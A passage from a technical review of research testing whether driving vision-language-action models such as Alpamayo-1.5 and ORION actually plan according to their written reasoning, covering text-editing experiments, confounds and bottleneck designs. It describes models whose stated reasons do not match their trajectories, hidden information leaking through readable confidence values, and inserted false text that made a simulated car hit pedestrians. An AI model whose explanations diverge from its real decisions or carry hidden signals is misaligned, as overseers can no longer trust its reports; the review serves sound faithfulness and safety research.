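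The human labels provide a check on automatic scoring. A rule-based program that matched phrases in the text against thresholds for speed and curvature found only 9 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 of the 74 matches. Its agreement rate would have been 78%, close to the correct 74%, even though it misjudged 30 of the 100 pairs.

Bends in the road caused many of the errors when language models judged the pairs from raw coordinates. In one case, the text called for a nudge to the left around a trash bin. The lane curved right, so the planned path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading and appeared to contradict the text. Relative to the centre of the lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, which matched the text. When the researchers added lane positions to the input, the best language model found 21 of the 26 mismatches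 with only four false alarms.

This matters for a result from Manalu and colleagues, who compared the direction in the text with the side where the trajectory ended.

| Model | Trajectory ended on the stated side |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV scenes | 59 of 121 |

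By this measure, the word "left" or "right" in an Alpamayo text predicts the path no better than chance. Yet Mayumu and colleagues found perfect agreement for sideways nudges in Alpamayo-R1. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the scoring explains much of the difference. Manalu and colleagues judged direction by the end point of the path, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right could easily count as a contradiction. AutoVLA's left and right paths on DriveLM ended about 7 metres apart, so a gentle bend would rarely reverse the result. Rescoring the Alpamayo outputs with direction measured relative to the lane would show how many real contradictions remain.

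Mismatches can be useful warnings whatever their cause. In *Drive the Thoughts*, annotators judged 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matched ones.

### Degraded images change both outputs

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) found a much stronger statistical link between text and trajectory. They ran Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenarios, then repeated each run with eight kinds of image degradation, including noise, fog and darkness. The new trajectory deviated from the original by an average of 21.8 metres in the 5,443 cases where the text changed, and 4.1 metres in the 10,525 cases where the text was identical.

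These distances are less dramatic than they seem. The study defines the deviation as the L2 norm of the difference between two whole trajectories of 64 positions each:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Here dₜ is the distance between the two planned positions at step t. If every position shifts by the same distance d, the formula gives 8d. A deviation of 21.8 metres therefore corresponds to a typical shift of about 2.7 metres, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. The ratio is roughly five to one either way. The average error against the human drive rose by only 0.01 to 0.30 metres, depending on the degradation.

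One might conclude that the changed text altered the plan, but the degraded image could have changed both:

degraded image → text

degraded image → trajectory

This fork is enough to produce the result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose noise sometimes hides the car ahead. When it does, the text changes and the trajectory deviates by 20 metres. When the car stays visible, the text stays the same and the trajectory deviates by 4 metres. The deviation is five times as large when the text changes, even though the text has no effect on the plan in this example.

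The fork also explains the study's most impressive statistic, a correlation of 0.99 between how often the text changed and how far trajectories deviated across the eight degradations. In the invented model, light noise that hides the car in 20% of clips changes 20% of the texts and gives an average deviation of 7.2 metres. Heavy noise that hides it in 50% of clips changes 50% of the texts and gives an average deviation of 12 metres. Points for other noise levels lie on the same straight line, so the correlation would be 1.

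Random sampling may widen the gap further. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but the model samples its text first and then refines random noise into a trajectory. If both steps draw on the same sequence of random numbers, changing the text's length would also change the trajectory's starting noise. The trajectory could then change even if the text's content had no effect on it.

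Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the link is "correlational rather than causal". They propose using it as an alarm, which can work even if the link comes from a common cause. With the mildest noise, a change in the text flagged 78.7% of the deviations above 5 metres and gave false alarms in 4.1% of the other cases. With the heaviest noise, it flagged 63.3% and gave false alarms in 27.1%. But the test compares each degraded image with a clean copy, which a car driving through fog does not have.

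Mayumu and colleagues made a similar comparison after blurring the front camera image and covering part of it. They classified a response as "faithful" if both the text and the trajectory changed, which happened in 83.4% of cases. The fork model would also pass this test. Even with unchanged images, the text differed between random seeds in 88 of the 100 clips, so a change in the text after blurring is weak evidence of any response to the blur.

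### Better driving without better reasons

Priyadershi and Frtunikj also cut the text short after one token. The average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres, so generating the text seems to help the model drive. They caution that cutting the text also changed how much the model generated, and a benefit from generating more tokens would not depend on their content.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning *functional* if it improves the driving, and treat this as separate from faithfulness. Generating an explanation could improve the driving by giving the network extra steps of computation, even if the stated reason has nothing to do with the choice. An explanation that gives the true cause of a bad decision would be faithful but not functional.

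The researchers tested whether better reasons went with better driving in 200 scenes, using two versions of Alpamayo, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. An annotator looked at the image and the reasons each version wrote, then judged whether the two texts differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. Separately, the researchers recorded which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's, both sideways and along the direction of travel.

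Reinforcement learning improved the sideways position most reliably when it also improved the text. But it often improved the trajectory when the text stayed much the same, and sometimes when the text got worse. When the texts from before and after reinforcement learning were alike, the gains in lengthwise position, which reflects speed, were similar whether or not the texts fitted the scene.

A model's driving can therefore improve without its explanations improving, so falling trajectory error isn't evidence of better explanations. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether the text influences the plan, because the two versions have different weights and reinforcement learning may have improved how the model turns the same sentence into a path. Some of the groups were also small, and a single image often can't show whether a claim about another car's movement is true.

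### What a match or mismatch can establish

Foutter and colleagues describe an ideal faithful model as a chain:

scene → description → justification → manoeuvre → trajectory

In the ideal model, each step depends only on the one before it. They argue that neighbouring steps in such a model must always be consistent, so an inconsistency shows that a model falls short of this ideal. They also state that consistency doesn't prove a model meets the ideal, because a model can write a perfectly consistent text and compute its trajectory by another route. They still use consistency as a training signal in a critic model called Pinocchio.

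Even the claim that a faithful explanation must match the scene assumes that each step follows sensibly from the last. In the earlier example of a model that brakes for a poster, the explanation is faithful but does not match the scene. Such mismatches are evidence that the model misperceived the scene or invented details, and an engineer should want to know about them, but they do not show that the text had no part in the decision.

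A mismatch with the trajectory is more serious. If an explanation states that the car will stop but the planned trajectory continues without slowing, the explanation is wrong about the decision. It may still have influenced the plan, which might have been faster without it. This evidence is strongest when people have checked the case against the lane and the other traffic, as in *Drive the Thoughts*.

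A match between the explanation and what the car sees and does rules out an obviously false report, but it doesn't show how the text and the trajectory are causally related. The text may have guided the trajectory, or the scene may have produced both. The model may also have chosen a manoeuvre before writing the text, which would then fit the plan much as Kim and colleagues' generator could fit its sentences to an action it already knew. *Drive the Thoughts* cites an evaluation which found that ORION's reasoning had no causal effect on its actions. AutoVLA's 187 matches out of 202 are compatible with any of these possibilities.

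## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the trajectory changes

To find out whether written reasoning guides the trajectory, researchers have to change or remove the text. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) removed it during training and proposed that driving VLAs produce their reasoning as a by-product. In 2026 studies, researchers instead edited the text of trained models. Their results agree that ORION's plans do not follow the meaning of its text but disagree about Alpamayo-1.5.

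### Models trained with and without reasoning

Song and colleagues built a training set of about 50,000 scenes from nuPlan, a large collection of real driving recordings. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose language model, wrote the reasoning for each scene. It was given the path the human driver went on to take, a practice that Huang and colleagues found to encourage invented reasons, but it also received the true positions of nearby objects. Song and colleagues then trained copies of one vision-language model on different versions of this data, leaving out the reasoning, the images, or a block of text giving the car's motion, past path and route. The table gives scores out of 100 for three-second plans.

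| Training data | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 | 0.33 m |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 | 0.32 m |
| Reasoning and images, but no motion, past path or route | 54.56 | 79.19 | 2.26 m |

Training the model to write reasons brought no visible benefit, and neither did giving it camera input. Removing the motion and route text lowered the score by 38 points in open loop and 13 in closed loop. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate plans did not make the reasoning more useful. Song and colleagues concluded that the reasoning is "an ancillary byproduct rather than a causal mediator".

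As Manalu and colleagues point out, this comparison of separately trained models can't show whether one model's trajectory depends on its text. As in any ablation, the model trained without reasoning can learn the same plan from other inputs. The equal scores do show that a model can do well on this benchmark without reasoning. But a model without images does just as well, so the benchmark is a poor test of the benefits of reasoning.

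Song and colleagues ran one small test on a finished model. They replaced the driving decision in its text with an incompatible one from another scene, kept the images the same, and had the model generate the trajectory from there. The open-loop score fell from 92.56 to 92.39 and the closed-loop score from 92.38 to 92.17.

The open-loop score could hide a large change because it depends on thresholds. A three-second plan counts as a miss only if one of its positions is more than 6 metres from the human driver's. A plan that ends 1 metre from the human's position could therefore shift by another 4 metres without losing a point. The closed-loop score is better evidence, since a car that stopped for no reason would lose points for lack of progress. However, replacing the images with those of a contradictory scene had as little effect as editing the text. This model apparently planned almost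 entirely from the car's motion and route, so the text result may not hold for models that use their cameras.

Another test shows how strong that reliance was. The researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's past path, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The model's planned turn reversed, but its text still gave correct reasons for the original turn. They found this contradiction in every sample they inspected.

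### How to edit the text of a finished model

A researcher can test how a driving VLA's written reasoning influences its trajectory by replacing the reasoning with different text, keeping the input and random numbers the same, and comparing the two trajectories. The pedestrian example shows what to expect in the two extreme cases, again with invented distances for a three-second plan.

| Image | Text | If the plan follows the text | If the plan follows the image |
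|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | "Slow down for the pedestrian" | 21 m | 21 m |
| Pedestrian | "The road is clear" | 30 m | 21 m |
| Empty road | "Slow down for the pedestrian" | 21 m | 30 m |
| Empty road | "The road is clear" | 30 m | 30 m |

Only the rows in which the text contradicts the image distinguish the two cases. Counting matches in normal driving mostly covers the other rows.

Foutter and colleagues set a strict standard for such edits. If a researcher overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", a faithful model must turn right, and information from the image must not be able to bypass the edited text and restore the original plan. No driving VLA in these studies meets that standard, so it is more useful to measure how far the plan moves. This measurement is only meaningful with several controls.

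Re-inserting the model's own text unchanged checks whether the editing software itself alters the trajectory. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this check on three models in *VLADriveBench*. The trajectories of Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5 stayed exactly the same, and ORION's differed by less than 2 millimetres. The researchers also fixed the random noise from which Alpamayo's trajectories start, so that a longer text could not change the noise by accident, as may have happened in Priyadershi and Frtunikj's study.

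Re-inserting the original text can't reveal whether the software fails to deliver new text to the model, because the plan would stay the same either way. Such a failure would also make every edit appear to have no effect. A study that finds no effect therefore needs another edit that does change the plan, to show that the model received the text.

A model may also react to a change of wording that leaves the meaning intact. To allow for this, Manalu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each text and subtracted the paraphrase's effect:

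effect = D(edited, own) − D(paraphrased, own)

Each term is the distance between the trajectory from the altered text and the one from the model's own text. If contradicting the decision moves the plan by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.6, the difference of 0.3 metres is attributed to the change in meaning.

The subtraction can hide a small but consistent effect, because distances have no direction. Suppose rewording moves the end of the plan forwards or backwards by 0.6 metres, equally often, and a reason to brake also moves it back by 0.3 metres every time. The edited plans then end either 0.3 or 0.9 metres from the original. Their average distance is 0.6 metres, the same as for the paraphrase, so the subtraction gives zero. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring whether the plan gets longer or shorter.

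To test whether the model needs meaningful text, researchers can delete the reasoning or replace it with filler, which is the same number of meaningless tokens, such as dots and line breaks. If filler changes the plan more than inserting a contradictory decision does, the model depends more on having its usual kind of text than on what the text means.

Finally, a half-metre change in trajectory is hard to interpret without a reference. Manalu and colleagues blank the same model's camera images and report the effect of each edit as a percentage of the change that blanking causes. This makes models that drive differently comparable, but blanking is a drastic intervention, and the choice of reference matters for Alpamayo-1.5.

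### ORION reacts to words but not to their meaning

Nguyen and colleagues worked in the CARLA simulator, where ORION's training data also comes from. They first compared the unedited text with the plan in scenes with a single pedestrian, stopped car, traffic light or stop sign. ORION's stated intention for its speed matched its plan 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Alpamayo-1.5's rate fell as low as 13% when it was 10 to 20 metres from a car blocking its lane. They attribute much of the decline at close range to timing, because the car slowed early and the text still called for braking when it was barely moving.

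By this measure ORION had the better explanations, but in scenes with a pedestrian in the lane, 50% to 72% of its texts mentioned objects that weren't there. Of 126 outputs that the researchers read closely, 14% contradicted themselves.

Editing the text gave a very different impression. The next table shows the average change in the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds on an empty city street with a green light.

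| Text inserted into ORION | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| Its own text | 0.00 m |
| Stop for a pedestrian | +0.19 m |
| Stop for an animal | +0.21 m |
| Stop for a red light | +0.22 m |
| A text ORION wrote at a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |

Each explicit reason to stop that the researchers inserted made the planned trajectory longer. When ORION drove with the pedestrian text inserted at every step, its average speed rose from 6.45 to 8.17 metres per second.

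The only coherent text in the table that shortened the plan described a clear road with one car in the distance and recommended keeping the current speed. ORION had written it while braking, and it still shortened the plan when the researchers inserted it elsewhere. Shuffling its words barely changed the effect.

ORION regularly uses the word "depicts" to begin its scene descriptions, as in "the scene depicts an urban street". Repeating the word nearly doubled the effect of the original text. Three repetitions made the plan 0.23 metres longer, while 150 made it 3.7 metres shorter.

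Changing ORION's text changes the trajectory, and the text therefore has authority over the plan in Cercola and colleagues' sense. Yet a passenger cannot reliably learn anything about the plan from what the text means. Any change in the tokens can alter the single vector that ORION's planner receives, and training did not force the planner to respond to these changes in a way that matches the meaning of the words.

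The reasons to stop are better evidence about normal driving than the page of repeated words. Nguyen and colleagues wrote the reasons in ORION's own format, whereas a page of repeated words is arguably unlike anything in its training. The red-light text mentioned the red light in all three of its parts, and the plan still got longer. ORION's text and plans must therefore agree so often mostly because the scene shapes both, as in the fork model.

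### Inserting reasons to brake into Alpamayo-1.5

Alpamayo-1.5 normally writes one sentence, which Nguyen and colleagues replaced with another in the same style. The language model processed the new sentence as its own output, so the trajectory module received the original camera information and the new text. The table shows the results on the same empty city street. The "One plan" column compares two plans from the same moment, and the other columns show how far the car had fallen behind or pulled ahead when it drove with the inserted text.

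| Inserted reason | One plan, at 2 s | Driving, after 2 s | Driving, after 4 s | Driving, after 5.9 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian blocks the lane | −0.35 m | −1.6 m | −7.7 m | −14.9 m |
| A stationary car blocks the lane | −0.39 m | −2.1 m | −10.2 m | −20.1 m |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.08 m | 0.0 m | 0.0 m | +0.2 m |

Unlike ORION, Alpamayo-1.5 changed its plans in the direction the text called for. The acceleration text had a small but consistent effect on a single plan, but the effect disappeared when the model drove. On an empty suburban road, the reasons to brake had nearly the same effect on a single plan, about 0.33 metres each, and the acceleration text had a larger effect than before, 0.23 metres.

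The braking effect grew quickly once the car drove. After two seconds, the car with the stationary-car text was already five times as far behind as a single plan would suggest. Alpamayo-1.5 plans again at every step, and each new plan starts from a slower car whose recent motion shows that it has been braking. Because recent motion has such a strong effect on this model's planned speed, an inserted sentence could start a slowdown that the motion input then reinforces:

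text → slightly slower car → recent motion → slower plan

The model's own text could apparently also keep the car stuck. On the suburban road, Alpamayo-1.5 finished none of its four runs, and its text mentioned speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When the researchers inserted the acceleration text, the car finished the route every time.

They then put an obstacle on the road and kept inserting the message that the road was clear, to see whether text could override a real danger. Without the false text, the car always stopped.

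| Obstacle | Runs in which the false text caused a crash |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | 4 of 4 |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | 3 of 4 |
| Stopped car filling the lane | 0 of 4 |

Nguyen and colleagues infer that text can override weak visual evidence but not strong evidence. Four runs per obstacle are too few to show how strong the evidence must be to prevent this, and a car differs from a pedestrian in more than visibility. Still, seven crashes in eight runs with a pedestrian show that the text can determine whether the vehicle stops. Text that influences driving is therefore useful for explanation but also dangerous, because its errors affect steering and braking.

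Alpamayo-R1 responded much less. Its plans shortened by 0.04 metres with the pedestrian text and 0.07 metres with the stationary-car text. The researchers credit the difference to Alpamayo-1.5's reinforcement learning, which rewarded consistency between text and trajectory. But they note that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger language model and learned from more data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

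The paper treats the size of all the Alpamayo effects as an upper limit because both models were trained on real recordings, and unfamiliar simulated images probably weaken the visual evidence that competes with the text.

### Contradicting the decision on real recordings

Manalu and colleagues used real camera images from 799 scenes in DriveLM, a dataset that adds driving questions to nuScenes, and 349 events in PhysicalAI-AV. They contradicted each model's decision by having a language model rewrite it, negating it with a fixed template, or replacing it with a decision from another scene. For example, a reason to nudge left around a truck became a reason to nudge right.

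The table gives the average displacement between the plans before and after each edit, minus the effect of a paraphrase. The last column gives the change when the camera images are blank.

| Model and data | Deleted | Filler | Other scene's decision | Rewritten | Negated | Cameras blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 m | 0.39 m | 0.01 m | 0.20 m | 0.02 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 m | 0.19 m | 0.02 m | −0.02 m | 0.11 m | 2.41 m |
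| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.67 m | 0.44 m | 0.11 m | 0.26 m | 0.04 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.22 m | 0.03 m | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 0.10 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.01 m | 0.10 m | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 0.60 m | 3.28 m |

Deleting the text that AutoVLA and ORION generated changed their trajectories more than contradicting it did. Rewriting the decision affected ORION no more than paraphrasing did. This fits the simulator results, but it is a weaker test because the edits changed ORION's justification and left the recommended action before it in place. The edits to AutoVLA's text also changed only the explanation of the action, so some of the difference between deletion and contradiction may come from how much text each one changed.

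Alpamayo-1.5 shows the reverse pattern. Deleting its sentence had almost no effect, but all three contradictions moved the plan by about half a metre or more. The text probably repeats what the model can usually also get from the images and its recent motion, so the plan changes little when the text is missing but shifts when the text disagrees with those sources. A researcher who had only deleted the text would have wrongly concluded that the model ignores it.

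If a model responds to the meaning of its written reasoning, the three kinds of contradiction should change its trajectory by similar amounts. They do for Alpamayo-1.5 but not for Alpamayo-R1, whose trajectory moved by 0.48 metres when a language model rewrote its decision and by at most 0.10 metres with the other two kinds. Alpamayo-R1 may have been reacting to something peculiar about the rewritten sentences rather than to their meaning.

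The largest effect of editing the reasoning on Alpamayo-1.5's plan is only 19.46% of the effect of blanking its cameras. Manalu and colleagues therefore describe the link between reasoning and action as weak. They measure how far the plan moved but not whether it moved in the direction the new text specified, so their figures alone cannot show that the model followed the text. The simulator results provide some of this missing evidence, but only for speed.

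The evidence is less encouraging for steering. Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction, left or right, matched its path in only 71 of 155 cases, and the median end points of its "left" and "right" paths were 1 centimetre apart. Bends in the road may explain some of this.

AutoVLA's 187 matches out of 202 now look like weaker evidence of faithfulness. On the same DriveLM scenes, its "left" and "right" paths ended about 7 metres apart, but a rewritten decision moved the end of the path only 0.39 metres more than a paraphrase did. The two distances are not directly comparable, because not every rewritten decision reversed a turn, but the effect should be much larger if the text controlled the turns. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction as input, which could produce both the stated direction and the path.

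### Removing the object that the text names

The edits do not show whether the text depends on what the cameras record. Manalu and colleagues therefore took the object that a model gave as its reason, erased it from every camera frame where it appeared, and had the model generate new text and a new plan. They removed 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. They chose the removal tool from three that five people had rated, and it scored 4.61 out of 5 for realism and completeness. It also removes shadows and reflections, which could otherwise reveal that a vehicle had been there.

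The new texts no longer cited the missing object. The explanations thus depended on what was in the scene, unlike ORION's in CARLA, which cited invented objects. But the new plan did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's original explanation was that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the explanation changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed roughly the same. The researchers describe such cases but do not report how often they occurred.

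When both the text and the plan change, the result is as ambiguous as it was with degraded images. One could resolve this by combining the edited images with the original text, and the original images with the new text. If the plan changed only with the new text, the text would be causing the change.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) also used real images, but of rare situations such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory matched every steering and speed action in its text in only 15.9% of scenarios. When text and trajectory disagreed, the text was usually right, so the planner was not using useful information that the text contained. Converting the stated actions directly into a path with a simple model of the car's motion typically gave better plans than the driving models' own trajectories.

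The researchers also removed the reasoning, or generated it so randomly that it became nonsense. Across the models they tested, nonsense had only a weak effect on planning, while removal helped in some cases and hurt in others. These results don't rule out a larger response to contradictory text. In Manalu and colleagues' test, filler barely changed Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory, but text stating a different decision moved it several times as far.

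### Five contradictory reasons at a green light

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) reached the most negative conclusion about Alpamayo-1.5. They took one nuScenes scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light and inserted five texts, one each calling for caution, an emergency stop, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. They repeated the test with the camera information hidden, the motion history hidden, and both hidden.

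Alpamayo-1.5's five paths stayed together in every version, though they should have spread apart if the text mattered. The text had no effect on the paths of OpenREAD, another driving VLA, when it had camera images. OpenREAD's paths began to spread when the researchers hid the cameras, and spread further when they also hid the motion history. Chembu and colleagues, who call the reasoning "functionally decorative", also removed Alpamayo-1.5's text altogether and found almost no change as long as the model had its other inputs.

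The deletion result agrees with Manalu and colleagues' 0.01 metres. The insertion result is much harder to reconcile with the other studies. Five contradictory texts made no difference even when the model had neither camera input nor motion history. This is especially odd because the text should have had the least competition from other inputs then, and in other experiments Alpamayo-1.5 responds to text even with all its inputs available.

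One possible reason is that the inserted text never properly reached the trajectory module. Alpamayo's trajectory module uses the language model's stored internal state, so an editing program has to rebuild that state from the new words. Nguyen and colleagues describe doing this and checking the result. Chembu and colleagues report no comparable check for Alpamayo-1.5, and they found no text that changed its plan. OpenREAD did respond to their inserted texts, but that doesn't show that the texts reached Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory module.

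They compared the paths by eye on a plot, which could also have concealed a real effect. When a car goes straight, gentler acceleration makes the path slightly shorter but leaves it on the same line, so a shift of 0.39 metres would be easy to miss. Left and right turns would be easier to spot, but the evidence for Alpamayo-1.5's text is weakest for steering.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that text can affect Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory. The researchers described a hypothetical change to the scene in the prompt, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crossing, and asked for a new path. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of 1,000 cases, and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34.0%. Only 16.8% of Alpamayo-1.5's paths earned a good grade for changing in the right direction. This doesn't refute the masking result, because a description in the prompt is not the model's own reasoning,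 but it makes it less likely that text has no effect on the model's path.

### Why the studies disagree about Alpamayo-1.5

Nguyen and colleagues call the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's text strong, Manalu and colleagues call it weak, and Chembu and colleagues found none. The first two studies measured different distances over different lengths of time, so their descriptions conflict less than they seem to.

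To make the reported changes roughly comparable, the table converts each one to the constant braking rate b that would produce it. If an edit makes the car brake at rate b, the new plan is bt²/2 shorter than the original after t seconds, and the average gap over a plan lasting T seconds is bT²/6. Alpamayo's plans last 6.4 seconds.

| Test of Alpamayo-1.5 | Images | Equivalent braking |
|---|---|---|
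| Reason to brake inserted, one plan | Simulated, empty road | 0.17–0.20 m/s² |
| Decision rewritten, one plan | Real recordings | about 0.1 m/s² |
| Cameras blanked, one plan | Real recordings | about 0.5 m/s² |
| Reason to brake inserted at every step while driving | Simulated, empty road | 0.8–1.3 m/s² |

After the conversion, the effect on a single plan was about twice as large in the simulator as on real recordings, a modest difference for two studies with opposite main conclusions. This comparison is rough. The conversion treats every change as braking, although some of the change on real recordings is probably sideways, particularly when the cameras go blank. The conversion also does not account for the paraphrase correction, which only one of the studies applied.

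The unfamiliar images in CARLA probably cause some of this gap, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest. The empty road may also contribute. Nothing in an empty street forces the car to keep its speed, so little in the scene counteracts a text that mentions a nonexistent pedestrian. In real traffic, a moving car ahead or a bend in the road limits which plans are sensible. Even in the simulator, strong visual evidence can completely override the text, as it did when a stopped car filled the lane. The text's influence therefore probably varies from scene to scene, and a single average for the model doesn't show this variation.

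Most of the remaining disagreement comes from what each study counts as a large effect. Nguyen and colleagues divide the average change by its spread. For the inserted reasons to brake, the result is about 1, which conventionally counts as large. This means the text had a consistent effect, since a change of 0.39 metres can score as highly as one of 4 metres if the individual results vary less. Manalu and colleagues instead compare the effect of the text with that of removing all vision, which hides the road as well as the traffic from the model. A speed instruction could have its full intended effect and still change the trajectory less than removing vision does.

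A fairer standard would be the change the inserted sentence calls for. Even gentle braking, at 1.5 metres per second squared, would shorten a plan by 3 metres after two seconds. The inserted reasons changed the plan by 0.35 to 0.39 metres, about an eighth of that, so by this standard the text has a weak effect on any one plan. Some resistance to the text is desirable, since a car should not stop on an empty road because of a sentence that its cameras contradict, but this resistance limits how much of the plan the sentence can explain.

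The effect accumulated over about six seconds of driving supports the opposite label, because the same sentences slowed the car almost as much as ordinary gentle braking would. The test is artificial because it repeats one false reason at every step, whereas a model's own errors may last only a moment. But the invented speed bumps on the suburban road suggest that false reasons can also persist when no experimenter inserts them.

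Cercola and colleagues found that swapping the text affected Alpamayo-1.5's planned speed less than changing the car's recent motion or blanking its cameras did. The difference between one plan and many also explains this result, because they tested each text swap on a single plan and held the car's recent motion fixed. In continuous driving, the text can change that motion and so influence later plans.

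The evidence that the written reasoning has some influence on speed is stronger than the evidence that it has none. It comes from two groups that used different images and edits, and both checked their method by re-inserting the model's own text. The null result comes from one scene, with no check that the edited text reached the model. To measure the influence in realistic conditions, researchers could insert the same reasons to brake into real recordings, analyze empty and busy roads separately, and then let the model drive through reconstructed streets like those Cercola and colleagues used. They should also insert reasons to turn and measure the response relative to the lane, because no study has yet shown that Alpamayo-1.5 steers according to its text.

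## Designs and training methods meant to make explanations faithful

Editing a trained model shows how much a readable output influences its plan. Some developers have tried to guarantee that influence from the start by restricting what the planner receives. Others leave the planner's inputs alone and train the network to make its explanations and plans agree. Restricting the inputs rules out certain influences by design, but the effect of training can only be determined by testing.

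### Planners with only readable inputs

In a model with a hard bottleneck, the planner computes

plan = P(b, s, c)

where b is the readable description of the street, s is the car's ego status and c is the navigation command. If two streets produce the same b, the planner cannot tell them apart, so any response to the street must come from something in b. The guarantee doesn't cover the other inputs. A planner with a hard bottleneck can still ignore b and simply continue the car's current motion.

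PlanT (Renz et al., 2022), the predecessor of PlanT 2.0, has a bottleneck of this kind. Its list contains nearby vehicles and sections of the route, each described by a few numbers such as position and size. When an engineer deletes a vehicle from the list, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did with PlanT 2.0, no grid or hidden vector still contains it, so the test is much cleaner than deleting a query in UniAD. But the list alone doesn't show which entries affected the decision.

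The list also limits what the car can respond to. If the detector misses a cyclist, PlanT plans as if the lane were empty, and investigators can correctly see from the list why the car crashed. In the example from the UniAD paper, the planner may have responded to two vehicles that its tracker had missed, which PlanT could not have done. Weng and colleagues measured a large loss in performance when they gave a learned planner only boxes, although Look's hand-written planners did well with UniAD's readable outputs.

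Other designs use a cost map. The Neural Motion Planner, which Zeng and co-workers presented in 2019, computes a cost for each place around the car at each future moment. It then generates many possible trajectories and chooses the one with the lowest total:

cost(τ) = Σₜ C(τₜ, t)

Here τₜ is the planned position at time t. The map determines the choice, so it faithfully shows which positions the planner penalized, but not why. A high cost in the lane could come from a pedestrian or from a shadow. The boxes the model displays don't necessarily show which, because they are a separate output of the same network.

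MP3, published by Casas, Sadat and Urtasun in 2021, calculates its costs from a predicted map and predicted occupancy, so an engineer can trace a cost to an occupied patch of road. Suppose driving on costs 10p, where p is the probability that a patch in the car's path is occupied, and braking costs 3 because the car makes less progress. The planner then brakes whenever p is above 0.3. UniAD's learned planner cannot be explained this exactly.

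ST-P3, a camera-based model from 2022, scores trajectories with a cost function, but a small network then adjusts the chosen trajectory using front-camera features, partly to account for traffic lights. This gives the planner useful information that the cost function lacks, but it also means those features can affect the final trajectory without passing through the readable output.

Foutter and colleagues' ideal chain of written reasoning is a hard text bottleneck, because the trajectory depends only on the last item, a pair of decisions such as "yield" and "lane keeping". A planner given only these words could not work out where to stop, because they contain no distances. Developers therefore have a good reason to let the trajectory module use the images too. Still, words may be enough more often than expected, since Wagner and colleagues typically got better plans by converting a model's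 stated actions into a path than by using the model's own trajectory.

### Hidden information in readable numbers

Even a planner that receives only labelled quantities can use information that the labels don't describe. This problem occurs in *concept bottleneck models*, which Koh and co-workers studied in 2020. A typical one identifies a bird by first predicting attributes such as wing colour, then choosing a species from those attributes alone. In 2021, Mahinpei and co-workers showed that the predicted attributes can carry extra information, a problem called *leakage*. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a network's confidence that a digit was a 4 or a 5 helped a second model tell whether other digits were odd or even.

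Leakage is possible because the network passes on a confidence rather than a yes or no. In a driving model, one pedestrian might get a confidence of 0.912 and another 0.917. A display that draws a box around anything above 0.5 would show both the same way. If engineers train perception and planning together, the network could learn to give the higher value to pedestrians who are about to step into the road. The planner would then brake for the right people, but the display wouldn't show why.

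If the list has 30 objects, the third decimals of their confidences can form 10³⁰ combinations, which leaves plenty of room for such signals. A network probably uses at most a tiny fraction of these combinations, but a few are enough to carry information that the labels don't describe.

Training perception first and then freezing it prevents it from learning to encode hidden information for the planner. Some leakage is still possible, because a learned planner can discover accidental patterns in the confidence scores. Passing on only a yes or no for each detection removes most of the capacity for hidden information, but the planner then can't slow down slightly for a possible pedestrian. Positions can also carry hidden information in their last decimal places.

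Engineers can easily test for hidden information by rounding every value to the precision on the display and checking whether the plan changes more than the rounding justifies. Hand-written planners like Look's have an advantage because they can't learn a hidden code. Word choice can also carry hidden information in text explanations. ORION's response to the repeated word "depicts" shows that a planner can react strongly to a word that gives no reason for the manoeuvre.

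### Describing what the driving model detected

Another approach leaves the planner unchanged and gives its internal results to a separate language module. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) built such a module for both UniAD and VAD. The module receives the bird's-eye-view grid, the vectors for road users and their forecasts, the car's own query and the planned positions. A language model then describes what the car is doing and why.

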